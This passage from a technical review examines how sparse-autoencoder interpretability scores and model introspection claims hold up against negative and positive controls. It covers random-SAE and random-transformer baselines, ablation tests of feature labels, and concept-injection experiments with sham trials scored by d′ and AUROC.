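| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

Matryoshka SAEs rank last here, although they ranked first in the original study. Different settings may explain part of the conflict. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test plain TopK, they used between 15 and 45 active latents, and their main measure of direction matches each latent to a different feature. They also found that Matryoshka SAEs do badly when few latents are active, because many latents never become active, and they added a training term to reduce this. These inactive latents could explain the low score at k = 20, but they don't obviously explain the one at k = 100.

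The table also suggests that reconstruction is somewhat informative, since explained variance can help to rank similar SAEs. At k = 20, the four designs rank in the same order by explained variance and by recovery, and at k = 100 only two nearly tied designs swap places. However, the absolute value of explained variance is a poor guide to recovery, since BatchTopK explained 80% of the variance with an average similarity of only 0.32.

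### Fixing parts of an SAE at random values

No planted features exist in a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues turned to a negative control. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, and compared them with three partly random versions trained on the same 500 million tokens:

- The frozen decoder has random decoder vectors that never change. Training adjusts only the encoder and the offsets, so the SAE learns when each latent is active but not which direction it stands for.
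- The soft-frozen decoder also starts with random vectors. Training can turn each one, but only as long as its cosine similarity with its starting direction stays at 0.8 or more. The encoder learns freely.
- The frozen encoder has random encoder weights, which largely fix what activates each latent. Training adjusts the activation thresholds and the decoder.

In their headline comparison, the partly random versions scored 0.87 on interpretability against 0.90 for full SAEs, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. The detailed results for BatchTopK, averaged over three training runs with about 160 active latents, are less uniform.

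| Version | Explained variance | Probing (one latent) | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SAE | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The headline figure for probing comes from the frozen decoder and the figure for editing from the soft-frozen decoder. No single version did as well as the full SAE on every score. Korznikov and colleagues also compared full and partly random SAEs on a later layer of Gemma and on Llama-3-8B, which gave 30 comparisons per score. The full SAE was significantly better in all 30 on explained variance, in 21 on probing and in 20 on editing. With three runs per version, a non-significant difference is weak evidence of equality, so the abstract's word "match" is too strong for many of these comparisons.

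The editing results from the two sites outside layer 12 of Gemma are weak evidence for or against random SAEs. Full SAEs scored between 0.51 and 0.53 there, barely above what an edit with no effect should score. One frozen-decoder SAE on Llama evidently failed to train, with an explained variance of 0 and a probing accuracy of exactly 0.5, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, against 0.527 for the full SAE. The editing test therefore did not meet the standard of a positive control at these two sites, and the near-ties there are not evidence that random SAEs edit as well as trained ones.

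### What the frozen versions can still learn

Interpretability and probing scores depend only on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. Freezing the decoder leaves about 170 million encoder weights trainable on real activations, so a latent can become a good detector for some concept even if its decoder vector points in a random direction. Korznikov and colleagues also drew the decoder vectors in the table's frozen version from a distribution with the same covariance as the real activations, so the vectors were not wholly random. This raised the explained variance from 0.43 to 0.57.

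The frozen encoder is the stricter control for these two scores, and it did worse. Only about 30% of its latents had an interpretability score above 0.7, and its probing accuracy was significantly below the full SAE's. It still did clearly better than guessing. Korznikov and colleagues attribute such results to the size of the dictionary, because among tens of thousands of latents some will correlate with a concept by chance, and the labels are then used to select the best one.

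Editing passes the changed latents through the decoder, so freezing the decoder is a real test for this task. The frozen-decoder version scored 0.554, close to the floor. Only the soft-frozen decoder version matched the full SAE on editing, and it can also learn more than the other partly random versions.

Korznikov and colleagues argue that the soft-frozen decoder cannot have found real features. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the probability that a given feature has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with any starting vector is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This rules out a close match, but a unit vector that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction can still have a component of length √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 in a learned direction. Every decoder vector could therefore reach a similarity of about 0.6 with some real feature, far above the 0.02 typical of a random vector.

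Raising the minimum similarity from 0.8 to 0.95 limits the learned component to a length of at most 0.31. Explained variance then fell to 0.691, the probing score to 0.637 and the editing score to 0.681. The probing and editing scores were only slightly lower than at 0.8, which supports the view that they depend weakly on the quality of the directions.

One possible defence of SAEs is that groups of latents represent concepts even when single latents do not. Korznikov and colleagues tested this with probes on five latents. The full BatchTopK SAE scored 0.849 and the version with a frozen decoder scored 0.797. They regard this gap of 0.052 as marginal, but it is wider than the gap of 0.029 for one latent, so the full SAE gained more from combining latents.

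If an SAE can get a high score with a random component, a high score does not show that the same component has learned anything in a fully trained SAE. The fully trained SAE's features may still be meaningful, since an SAE that had found every real feature could get the same score. The latents of the partly random SAEs may be meaningful too, because they respond to real activations. Korznikov and colleagues found some that responded to words for kindness or to expressions about deadlines. They say they are criticising evaluation methods, not SAEs as such.

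They overstep this limit once, when they infer that TopK's success with planted features was an artefact of the artificial data. They base this on Gemma, where partly random versions of TopK also scored nearly as well as the full TopK SAE. But that near-tie is not evidence that TopK failed to find real features if these scores cannot show whether an SAE has found them.

### SAEs trained on random transformers

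Another negative control randomises the language model instead of the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary TopK SAEs on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They used three kinds of random model: the model before training, a model with all weights redrawn to match the mean and variance of the trained ones, and a model with redrawn weights but the trained token embeddings. As a further control, they gave the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so a repeated token got a different input each time.

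To measure interpretability, they used a variant in which a language model sees passages with some tokens marked and judges, from a latent's description, whether the marks are in the right places. They computed the AUROC on 100 latents per SAE. In the largest model, the curves for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance, which shows that the procedure can return a low score. Explained variance and the similarity between original and rebuilt activations were also generally closer between trained and random models than between either and the noise control.

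Researchers often also score SAEs by the share of the model's predictive performance that remains when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations. Heap and colleagues point out that this score is uninformative for a random model, which predicts text badly with or without the replacement.

Heap and colleagues did find one measure that separated the trained models from the random ones, the entropy of each latent's activation across different tokens. This entropy is low if the latent responds to one token and high if it responds to many. It rose in later layers of trained models but tended to stay low in random models. One latent from a random model responded to the letters "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and "Dovlatov". Only the trained model had latents that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions.

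A random network can produce single-token latents because it passes on structure already in the text. If an input x is a sparse sum of directions, multiplying it by a random matrix W gives a sparse sum of new directions with the same coefficients, and an SAE can recover these new directions. Heap and colleagues also found signs in small artificial examples that random layers make their inputs sparser, but they leave open which effect is responsible in transformers.

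Interpretability scores did differ between trained and random networks in earlier work on a one-layer transformer, and Heap and colleagues saw lower scores for random versions of their smaller models. SAEs also extracted far more meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from a random one. Heap and colleagues suggest that language differs from chess because language concepts are rare in the data itself, while useful chess concepts need not be. Their paper was first titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They later narrowed the title to a claim about metrics, consistent with their statement that SAEs may well capture more from trained models than from random ones.

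SAE researchers seem to have accepted the finding but disputed its importance. A comment in the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* relays replies by Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and others that the results are valid but partly due to the procedure for generating and scoring descriptions. The commenter adds that SAEs may learn features of the data rather than of the model. This account is second-hand, but the entropy results are consistent with both points, since a description of a single-token latent easily scores well and the tokens come from the data. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes the underlying error more generally as a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim. As with probes, researchers have to test separately, by ablation, whether the model uses the concept in a latent's label.

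### Testing the scores with a perfect SAE

Researchers can also use planted features to test the scores themselves, because knowing the true features lets them build an SAE that is correct by construction. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) used this method to check several tests from SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE evaluations. He trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench data and added a perfect one, whose decoder contained the true directions and whose encoder returned the true activations.

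One test, spurious correlation removal, failed this positive control. In this test, the researcher trains a probe on deliberately biased data, such as data in which all doctors are men, then ablates the latents linked to the irrelevant attribute and measures how much of the bias disappears. At the test's usual setting, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than the perfect one. When the researcher ablated 500 latents, SAEs with a higher true quality of directions tended to score lower (rank correlation −0.64).

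Sparse probing did much better. For planted features that the SAEs were wide enough to learn, one-latent accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.70 with true quality. For the rarer features in Chanin's negative control, which the SAEs had no room for, the correlation was 0.01. These results are compatible with Korznikov and colleagues' view that probing scores are inflated, because a score can rank trained SAEs fairly well and still be high for a partly random SAE. Chanin also found that the score saturates with 16 latents. Nearly every trained SAE then exceeded 0.99 on single features, although their average similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

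He could not test automated interpretability or RAVEL this way, because the first needs natural text and the second needs a real language model. For these he measured noise by evaluating the same Gemma SAE five times with different random seeds. A difference between two single evaluations is reliable only if it is at least 0.016 on interpretability or 0.035 on one-latent probing. The probing gap between the full SAE and the frozen decoder is only 0.029, and it was also not significant in the three runs by Korznikov and colleagues. A newer version of the probing test uses 113 datasets instead of five and can reliably detect a difference of 0.004, so it could show whether the gap is real.

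Differences between training runs add to this noise. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design three times each and computed 34 measures. Only seven showed differences between variants that clearly exceeded the variation between runs and checkpoints. Four of the seven measure reconstruction, which was a poor indicator of feature recovery in the tests with planted features. The other three were the newer probing test with one latent, the same test with five latents, and the RAVEL score.

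## Feature labels that pass the null checks but fail an ablation test

Researchers usually name an SAE feature after the text that activates it. For example, they might label a feature "river" if it is active mostly just before that word. They can then check the label using random directions as negative controls. A label that passes this check reflects a real association with the word, but the model may not use the feature to predict it. Tianyu Wu's preprint *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* measures how often well-supported labels fail an ablation test of whether the model uses the feature this way.

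### Three acceptance rates

Wu describes a test of proposed findings by three rates:

- **Null acceptance** is the share of empty candidates, which lack the effect by design, that the test accepts.
- **Positive acceptance** is the share of genuine candidates that the test accepts.
- **Consequence agreement** is the share of accepted candidates that also pass an independent test of something that should follow if the finding is correct.

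Null acceptance estimates the false-positive rate and positive acceptance estimates sensitivity, but only for the candidates the researcher chose. In an earlier version, Wu defined null acceptance as the worst case over all possible nulls. If a test always gives the same verdict on the same candidate, that worst case is 1 whenever any null passes, so Wu now reports the average over a stated list of nulls.

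### A similarity score that ignores the map

Wu first applied these rates to maps between two language models. If two models represent text in similar ways, a linear map should translate one model's activations into the other's. Wu chose four pairs of layers from Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. For each pair, Wu fitted a ridge regression on half of 240 short Wikipedia passages and scored it on the other half. The map passed a descriptive test if it explained more than half of the variance (R² above 0.5) or if the two layers had a linear CKA above 0.5.

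CKA, short for centred kernel alignment, is a similarity score that Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed for comparing networks. Let X and Y be the activations of two layers for the same inputs, with one row per input and each column centred on zero. Then

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The numerator can also be calculated from XXᵀ and YYᵀ, which hold the dot products between every pair of inputs. The score is therefore high when inputs that are similar in one layer are also similar in the other.

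A random rotation U turns Y into YU. The dot products become YUUᵀYᵀ, which equals YYᵀ because UUᵀ is the identity matrix, so CKA doesn't change. Kornblith and colleagues wanted this property because the order of a network's neurons is arbitrary, and a score that depended on it would miss the similarity between two networks that differ only in that order.

The property is harmless when measuring whether two layers are similar, but it makes CKA useless for checking a particular map between them. In Wu's experiment, CKA compared the layers' own activations, so the map was not even part of the calculation. The table gives medians over the four pairs of layers.

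| Candidate map | R² | CKA | Accepted by the descriptive test | Correlation under intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 0.82 | 0.61 | 4 of 4 | 0.80 |
| Fitted on shuffled pairs | −0.04 | 0.61 | 3 of 4 | 0.00 |
| Genuine, then randomly rotated | −0.96 | 0.61 | 3 of 4 | −0.01 |
| Fitted to noise with the same covariance | −0.04 | 0.61 | 3 of 4 | 0.00 |
| Fitted on disjoint text | 0.65 | 0.61 | 3 of 4 | 0.01 |
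| Fitted to an untrained model | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0 of 4 | 0.00 |

The descriptive test accepted 12 of the 20 nulls, the same 12 that CKA alone would have accepted. At three pairs of layers, CKA was above 0.5 for every null except the untrained model. At the fourth pair, it was below 0.5 even for the genuine map. R² accepted only two nulls. Requiring both scores to exceed 0.5 would therefore have reduced the number of accepted nulls from 12 to two, but it would also have rejected at least one genuine map.

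The 60% rate also depends on which nulls Wu included. The first three Wu tried gave a null acceptance of zero. Wu judged them too weak and replaced them with harder ones.

A low CKA is also hard to interpret. According to the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), researchers took two identical sets of activations and reduced their CKA almost to zero by moving a single example in one set. The classes were still just as easy to separate.

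Wu's intervention test measures how the smaller model's activations at one position change when it reads a different text, the donor. It adds this change to the smaller model's activations, applies the map to the change and adds the result to the larger model's activations. It then correlates the resulting shifts in the two models' predictions. Wu ran 480 such interventions for each pair of layers and accepted a map if the median correlation exceeded 0.2. All four genuine maps passed and none of the 20 nulls did. When Wu kept the genuine map but mixed up the donors, the correlation fell to −0.09, so the agreement depends on inserting matching content.

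An earlier version of this intervention failed its negative control. It overwrote the activations at every position with one averaged donor vector, and a control made of random tokens scored 0.70, while the genuine pair scored 0.39. Overwriting every position had made both models predict the same frequent tokens. Changing the activations at only one position removed most of this shared effect.

### Labels from enrichment

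For the second experiment, Wu trained one TopK SAE at each of four sites: layers 4 and 8 of Pythia-160m, and layers 8 and 16 of Pythia-410m. The SAEs had 6,144 or 8,192 features, of which 32 were active at a time, and explained 93% to 99% of the variance. Wu trained each SAE on only 720 text sequences, whereas the Gemma SAEs in the previous section were trained on 500 million tokens. Too little training may therefore explain some of the weak features. Wu used 240 further sequences to choose the labels and another 240 for the ablation test.

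A feature's label is the token with the highest enrichment,

P(token comes next | feature is active) / P(token comes next).

If a token makes up 0.1% of the text but 5% of the tokens that follow when the feature is active, its enrichment is 50. The descriptive test accepts any feature with an enrichment above 4.

This ratio can mislead when tokens are rare. If a feature is active at F of N positions, including all n occurrences of a token, its enrichment is (n/F) / (n/N) = N/F, however small n is. In Wu's first attempt, the highest-scoring labels were tokens that occurred between three and 29 times, too few for an ablation test, so Wu then required at least 60 occurrences.

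All 16 nulls, four at each site, scored below the threshold, and none exceeded 1.2. The four types of null were the SAE's least active feature, a random direction, the decoder vector of the most enriched feature with its entries shuffled, and the same vector with noise added. Wu treated the last three as active wherever the model's activations projected positively onto them.

That choice probably made the nulls too easy to reject. No candidate can have an enrichment above N/F, so a direction with a positive projection at half of all positions cannot score more than 2. The noisy vector had an enrichment of at most 1.2, compared with 137 to 187 for the original features, even though its cosine similarity with the original was about 0.86. Wu concedes that these nulls test little. Even for these nulls, 0 false positives in 16 is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 17%. A random direction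 would be a harder null if its threshold made it active as rarely as a real feature. The SAEs with frozen random encoders in the previous section come close to that.

### What ablation adds

Between 605 and 1,453 features per site passed the enrichment test. Wu took the 150 most enriched at each, 600 in all, and removed each feature's contribution from the model's activations wherever it was active. If the model uses a feature to predict its label C, the loss should rise more where C comes next than elsewhere. The effect score for feature f is

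S_f = (ΔL_C − ΔL_¬C) / SE(ΔL_C − ΔL_¬C),

where ΔL_C is the average rise in loss at positions where C comes next, ΔL_¬C is the rise at all other positions, and SE is the standard error across text sequences. A feature has support if S_f exceeds 1.96 and ΔL_C is positive. For example, a rise of 0.30 before C and 0.02 elsewhere, with a standard error of 0.10, gives a score of 2.8. Wu had first used the ratio of the two rises, which becomes unstable when the second is close to zero, and one feature had scored 1,644.

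Ablating any active feature may disturb the model, so Wu matched each feature with three control features from the same SAE. The controls were active about as often and as strongly as the original feature but had different labels. Wu ablated them and measured the effect on the original feature's label.

Of the 600 features, 191 were excluded because their label appeared at fewer than 30 positions in the last part of the text, and another four because they had no suitable control, leaving 405. Of the excluded features, 118 had the same label, the token "send" in "Townsend". It occurred 140 times in one article in the part of the text used for labelling, and never in the part used for ablation. Median enrichment was 53 for the excluded features and 55 for the rest, so the exclusion did not favour features with stronger labels.

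Ablation supported 183 of the 405 features (45%), compared with 0.5% for the matched controls. The control rate makes the gap look slightly too large because it requires a majority of a feature's three controls to pass. Using only the first control gives 2%, close to the 2.5% that a threshold of 1.96 allows by chance. This is the fairer comparison for a single feature, and the gap is still wide.

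The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 0.29 to 0.58. It accounts for the many features that share a label, and is about as wide as 45 independent features would give. Support also fell slightly as less enriched features were included, from 0.55 for the ten most enriched features per site to 0.45 for all 150. The thousands of accepted features that Wu did not ablate may therefore have lower support.

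Before the first run with matched controls, Wu wrote down the main comparison and promised to withdraw the claim if the interval included zero. That run gave 0.46 for the features and 0.07 for the controls. Wu then made seven changes to the method, such as labelling features by the next token instead of the current one and leaving out features too rare to test. Counting those rare features as failures would lower the final figure from 0.45 to 0.31. Because of these changes, the published numbers are not a preregistered result, although the first run showed a large gap in the same direction.

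### A positive control for the ablation test

The remaining 55% of features might lack a specific effect, or the ablation test might have missed it. To find out how sensitive the test is, Wu used the planted effect described in the opening section. Wu ablated the gradient of the label's logit with respect to the activations, which is the direction in which a small change raises the logit fastest.

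This control worked at the two Pythia-160m sites, where the test detected 90% of the effects overall, but it mostly failed at layer 8 of Pythia-410m. At layer 16 of Pythia-410m, the control had the wrong sign in 19% of cases, and the test detected 55% of the effects.

Wu doesn't establish why. Perhaps the activations point against the gradient at some of these positions. Removing a component that lowers the logit raises the logit, which would help the prediction that the control was supposed to damage.

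The test still seems to detect effects in the larger model, Pythia-410m. The two smaller-model sites account for 204 of the 405 features, with a support rate of 0.40. By subtraction, about half of the 201 features in Pythia-410m had support, while at most two of their matched control sets did. A pass in Pythia-410m is therefore still evidence of a specific effect. But a failure has no clear interpretation, because without a working positive control we don't know how many real effects the test missed.

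The 0.40 from Pythia-160m is therefore easier to interpret than the overall 0.45. With π, s and α again standing for the share of real effects, the sensitivity and the false-positive rate, the expected share with support is

πs + (1 − π)α.

None of the matched controls passed at these sites, so α is close to 0. With s = 0.90, π = 0.40/0.90 ≈ 0.44. On these figures, missed effects account for only about four percentage points of the shortfall, and more than half of the labels don't describe what their features do to predictions.

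This estimate optimistically assumes that the test detects a feature's effect as readily as a gradient direction's. The gradient direction is chosen to have a strong effect, and Wu computed it on the same text used for the test. Wu also used the effect score both to decide which sites had a valid control and to count detections, which favours sites with high detection rates. If the test's sensitivity to real features were only 0.60, the same 0.40 would mean that two thirds of the features had a specific effect.

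### Adding a feature instead of removing it

Wu also added each feature at positions where it was normally inactive and measured whether this helped the model predict the label. This injection test supported 65% of the 405 features.

| | Injection supports the label | Injection does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Ablation supports the label** | 162 | 21 |
| **Ablation does not** | 100 | 122 |

Seventy percent of the features passed at least one of the two tests, and the other 30% passed neither. The injection result is weaker evidence because that test had no matched controls and was not part of the original plan. Some of the 100 features that passed only the injection test may have done so because adding a strong vector can affect many predictions.

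Other features may have a real effect that ablation cannot reveal. If several features promote the same token, removing one may change little, while adding it where all of them are inactive can still raise the token's probability. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) demonstrated another reason the two interventions can disagree, using a small network with known features. The network stored some pairs of features as opposite directions along one axis. An SAE latent on that axis was active for only one feature in the pair, so ablating it had no effect when the other was present. Changing the latent by hand still controlled the other feature's output. This cannot directly explain Wu's 100 cases, since Wu selected features that are active before their label, but it shows that a null result from ablation doesn't rule out an effect from injection.

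Earlier work on larger models would also predict a mismatch between labels and effects. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes input features, which respond to a pattern in the text, from output features, which make particular tokens more likely. In Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, few features were both. Input features dominated the first half of the layers and output features the last third. A feature in layer 8 responded strongly to the word "primary", but amplifying the feature hardly changed the probability of that word. At high strength, it made the model repeat "school", as if "primary" had just appeared in the text.

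*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a feature's description matches the text a model writes when the feature is amplified. A judge model had to pick that text from three sets, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. For one group of Gemma-2 SAEs, the judge succeeded in 49.2% of cases with descriptions based on activating passages and in 56.5% with descriptions based on the tokens the feature promotes. Wu's labels should match a feature's effect on output better than descriptions based on activating passages do, because they name the next token, but most of them still failed the ablation test.

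### The same ablation in larger models

Wu's models have at most 410 million parameters, and nobody has yet published a replication. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) made the nearest comparison at a larger scale in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*. They ablated features tied to a single token in models with up to 9 billion parameters. They also subtracted each feature's own contribution and used controls with similar activation strength. Ablation lowered the token's logit significantly more than the controls did in 178 of 208 layers.

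This is compatible with Wu's 0.45, because a layer can give a significant result even if many of its features do little. Ablating a feature changed the logit by more than 0.1 for 58% of number and digit features, but only 13% of content-noun features. Cho and colleagues also picked features whose decoder vectors resemble the token's embedding, which makes an effect on that token more likely. When they compared these features with others that were similarly aligned, the difference remained significant in eight of nine settings.

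Their results also depended on who had trained the SAE. After each ablation, they read the model's prediction directly from the same layer and checked whether the token's rank had at most doubled. In Gemma-3-1B, it had at most doubled for 91% of features from Google's GemmaScope SAEs and 68% of features from a set of BatchTopK SAEs. Both sets were tested on the same model, so other SAEs trained on Wu's four layers could give a support rate well above or below 0.45.

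## Asking models whether their activations were changed

Some experiments rely on a model's reports about itself rather than on measurements of its activations or predictions. Researchers change the activations on some trials, as a planted effect, and leave them unchanged on others, as a negative control. They then ask the model in ordinary language whether anything happened. Because they control the changes, they know the correct answer on every trial.

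### Concept injection

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested Anthropic's Claude models with a method called concept injection. To get a direction for a word such as "bread", he recorded the activations just before the model's reply to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for 100 other words. He told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so on half of the trials, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. On injection trials, he added the direction to the activations at one layer, from just before the question to the end of the answer.

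A second language model graded the answers. A trial was a success only if the model answered coherently, said it had detected a change and named the right concept, without naming the concept first. A model that wrote "bread" first could have inferred the change from its own text.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and layer, about two thirds of the way through the network. With 50 trials per setting, this figure has a standard error of about six percentage points, and it is probably a little too high because it is the best result from many settings. On 100 trials without an injection, none of the production models claimed to detect one. Some variants that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals raised many false alarms. Models without chat training also raised many, and their correct identifications did not outnumber their false alarms.

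The result also depends on the concept. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran 100 trials for each of 500 concepts. The average detection rate was 38.2%, with no false alarms, but rates for individual concepts ranged from 0 to 100%. The model detected 55 concepts, such as garlic and thunderstorms, at least 90% of the time, and never detected 63 others, such as silk and irony. A study with only a few concepts could therefore find almost any rate.

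### Why a raw yes-rate proves nothing

Sham trials can reveal that a model says "yes" on every trial, but not that an injection itself pushes the model towards "yes", because the shams lack that push. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only two of the 50 answers suggested that the model had recognised the injected concept.

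To test for such a push, he made the same injections while asking 20 unrelated questions whose correct answer is "no", such as whether Australia is larger than Asia. The share of "yes" answers did not rise. He also considered that an injection might make the model more likely to talk about the concept, and that claiming a detection would be the easiest way to do so. He therefore let the model name a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. The detection rate was still 18%.

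*Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) used a yes/no question to test whether a model could tell that its activations had been changed. The model seemed to detect injections at the earliest layer with up to 97.3% accuracy, even after a correction for its usual preference between the two answers. But the injections shifted the logits for "yes" and "no" on all yes/no questions, and this shift explained all of the apparent detection.

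The size of the shift on unrelated questions depends on which questions are chosen. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found that injection moved the probability of "yes" by less than 0.2 percentage points on questions with an obvious answer, but by up to 25.8 points on questions that the model often gets wrong. The largest shift on questions about introspection was 39.1 points, but in several conditions the probability moved more on the questions that the model often gets wrong.

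A question with an obvious answer is a weak control because its answer is hard to change. Suppose an injection raises the logit for "yes" by 2 relative to "no". If the model was undecided, the probability of "yes" rises from 50% to 88%. If the probability was 0.1%, it rises only to 0.7%, and asking 20 such questions would probably not reveal the change. Lindsey's control questions included "Are you a human?", so his experiment could have missed a moderate shift toward "yes". This is less of a concern for his experiment than for others because his production models also almost never said "yes" to the detection question without an injection.

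The control in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) is easy to misread. It asked Llama-3.1-8B whether 1 + 1 = 3. Across 12 combinations of layer and strength, the model's preference for "yes" on this question had a correlation of 0.999 with its preference for "yes" on the detection question. The average for the control question was close to zero, and the paper concludes that the model was genuinely sensitive to the injection. But a shift common to both questions would produce the same correlation. Whether that shift matters depends on its size on each question, which neither the correlation nor the average shows.

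### Three controls for three rival explanations

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) combined several controls in one set of experiments, with over 78,000 measurements on eight open models of 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. Ferrara altered each model's activations, mostly at layer 16, while it read questions from standard benchmarks, then asked it whether its computation had changed. The software can set activations to zero, rescale them, add noise to them or replace them.

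Each intervention trial was paired with a sham trial that used the same benchmark and follow-up questions but did not change the activations. This controls for any tendency of the model to say "yes" (or "no") whether or not its activations were changed.

A model might instead react to any disturbance, without access to the particular change. To test this, Ferrara also added random directions at the same site. Earlier studies had made the random vector as long as the injected one, but a random direction usually does less damage at the same length because it barely overlaps with the directions the network uses. He therefore matched the damage. He compared the model's next-token probabilities with the change (p) and without it (q) using the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

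JS = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m), with m = (p + q)/2,

where KL is the KL divergence from the earlier comparison of network weights. JS, too, is zero when the predictions are identical. He adjusted the length of the random vector until its average JS came as close as possible to that of the intervention.

The remaining alternative explanation is that the model reads its own output and notices that the text looks odd. As a control, a copy of the model with unaltered activations received only the visible text and answered the same questions in the third person. Anything this copy can infer doesn't require access to the altered model's activations.

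### d′ and AUROC

Let H be the hit rate, the share of intervention trials on which the model reports a change, and F the false-alarm rate, the same share for sham trials. Psychologists who study perception measure how well someone separates the two kinds of trial by

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.975) = 1.96. With 70% hits and 30% false alarms, d′ is 0.52 − (−0.52), or about 1.05. A model that always says "yes" has H = F, so its d′ is 0 even though it "detects" every intervention.

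This formula gives an infinite d′ for perfect performance because z(1) is infinite. Ferrara therefore replaces a rate of 1 with 1 − 1/(2N) and a rate of 0 with 1/(2N), where N is the number of trials. With 100 trials of each kind and no mistakes, the rates become 0.995 and 0.005, and d′ is 2.576 − (−2.576) = 5.15. This is the highest value 100 trials of each kind can give. The maximum is 3.29 for ten trials of each kind and 6.58 for 1,000.

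He also reports AUROC, which here measures how well the detection scores rank intervention trials above shams. With ties counted as half, plain yes/no answers give

AUROC = (1 + H − F)/2.

Answering "yes" every time therefore scores 0.5. A model with 20% hits and no false alarms, roughly Opus 4.1's result, would score 0.60.

When both rates are close to 0 or both are close to 1, d′ can be large even if the rates barely differ. In one experiment, Gemma-2-9B had a d′ of 0.531 over 88 pairs of trials, but an AUROC of only 0.511. Both figures are consistent with two "yes" answers on intervention trials and none on shams. The correction sets F to 1/176 instead of 0, and z magnifies the small difference between 1/176 and 2/88. A d′ of 0.232 for changes to SAE features is likewise consistent with a single "yes" in 192 trials. Ferrara sensibly relies on AUROC and the confidence intervals in such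 cases.

### The null result and how tightly it holds

None of the eight models reliably distinguished real interventions from sham ones. For three of the models, the table gives the share of readable answers that reported a change. These figures come from the experiment that covered all eight.

| Model | Intervention | Sham | Random perturbation | AUROC (intervention against sham) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
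| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 0% | 4.2% | 0.500 |
| GLM-4-9B | 6.7% | 4.5% | 38.0% | 0.500 |
| Mistral-7B | 94.9% | 89.5% | 100% | 0.527 |

Mistral's small advantage comes from 74 pairs. In a larger experiment on Qwen and Mistral alone, its AUROC over 3,646 pairs was 0.5011. Over the two models' combined 11,216 pairs, the AUROC was about 0.5007 and d′ was 0.0039 (95% interval 0.0017 to 0.0062). The interval excludes zero, so the result would count as detection under an ordinary significance test. But the models answered "yes" only about 16 more times on the 11,216 intervention trials than on the matching shams.

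An equivalence test suits this situation better. Instead of asking whether the effect differs from zero, it asks whether the data rule out an effect large enough to matter. The researcher sets a margin δ and runs two one-sided tests, one against the hypothesis that AUROC is at least 0.5 + δ and one against the hypothesis that it is at most 0.5 − δ. If both tests reject, the effect lies within the margin. Ferrara reports the smallest margin for which this works,

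δ = (AUROC − 0.5) + z × SE,

where SE is the standard error and z is 1.645 for a 5% significance level. The estimate is 0.07 percentage points above chance, and his p-values imply a standard error of about 0.02 points. This gives a margin of about 0.11 points at the 5% level. A margin of 0.15 points holds at p < 0.0001, while the data cannot exclude an effect of 0.10 points (p = 0.081).

This bound covers only sampling error, and the choice of how to score unreadable answers affects the result far more. The main analysis drops a pair if either answer is unreadable, and unreadable answers were more common on intervention trials than on shams. When Ferrara counted them as reporting no change, d′ fell from 0.004 to −0.122. That corresponds to an AUROC roughly two percentage points below chance, a difference more than ten times the stated bound. Neither scoring method suggests useful detection,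 but the data do not support a precision of 0.15 points.

The bound also comes from two models, Qwen, which almost always denied a change, and Mistral, which almost always reported one, so a weak internal signal would rarely have altered their answers. The experiment on all eight models had only 508 pairs, fewer than 100 per model, and its 95% interval for d′ ran from −0.041 to 0.043. Another experiment, which varied the layer and component type in three models, gave an AUROC of 0.5036 over 1,113 pairs.

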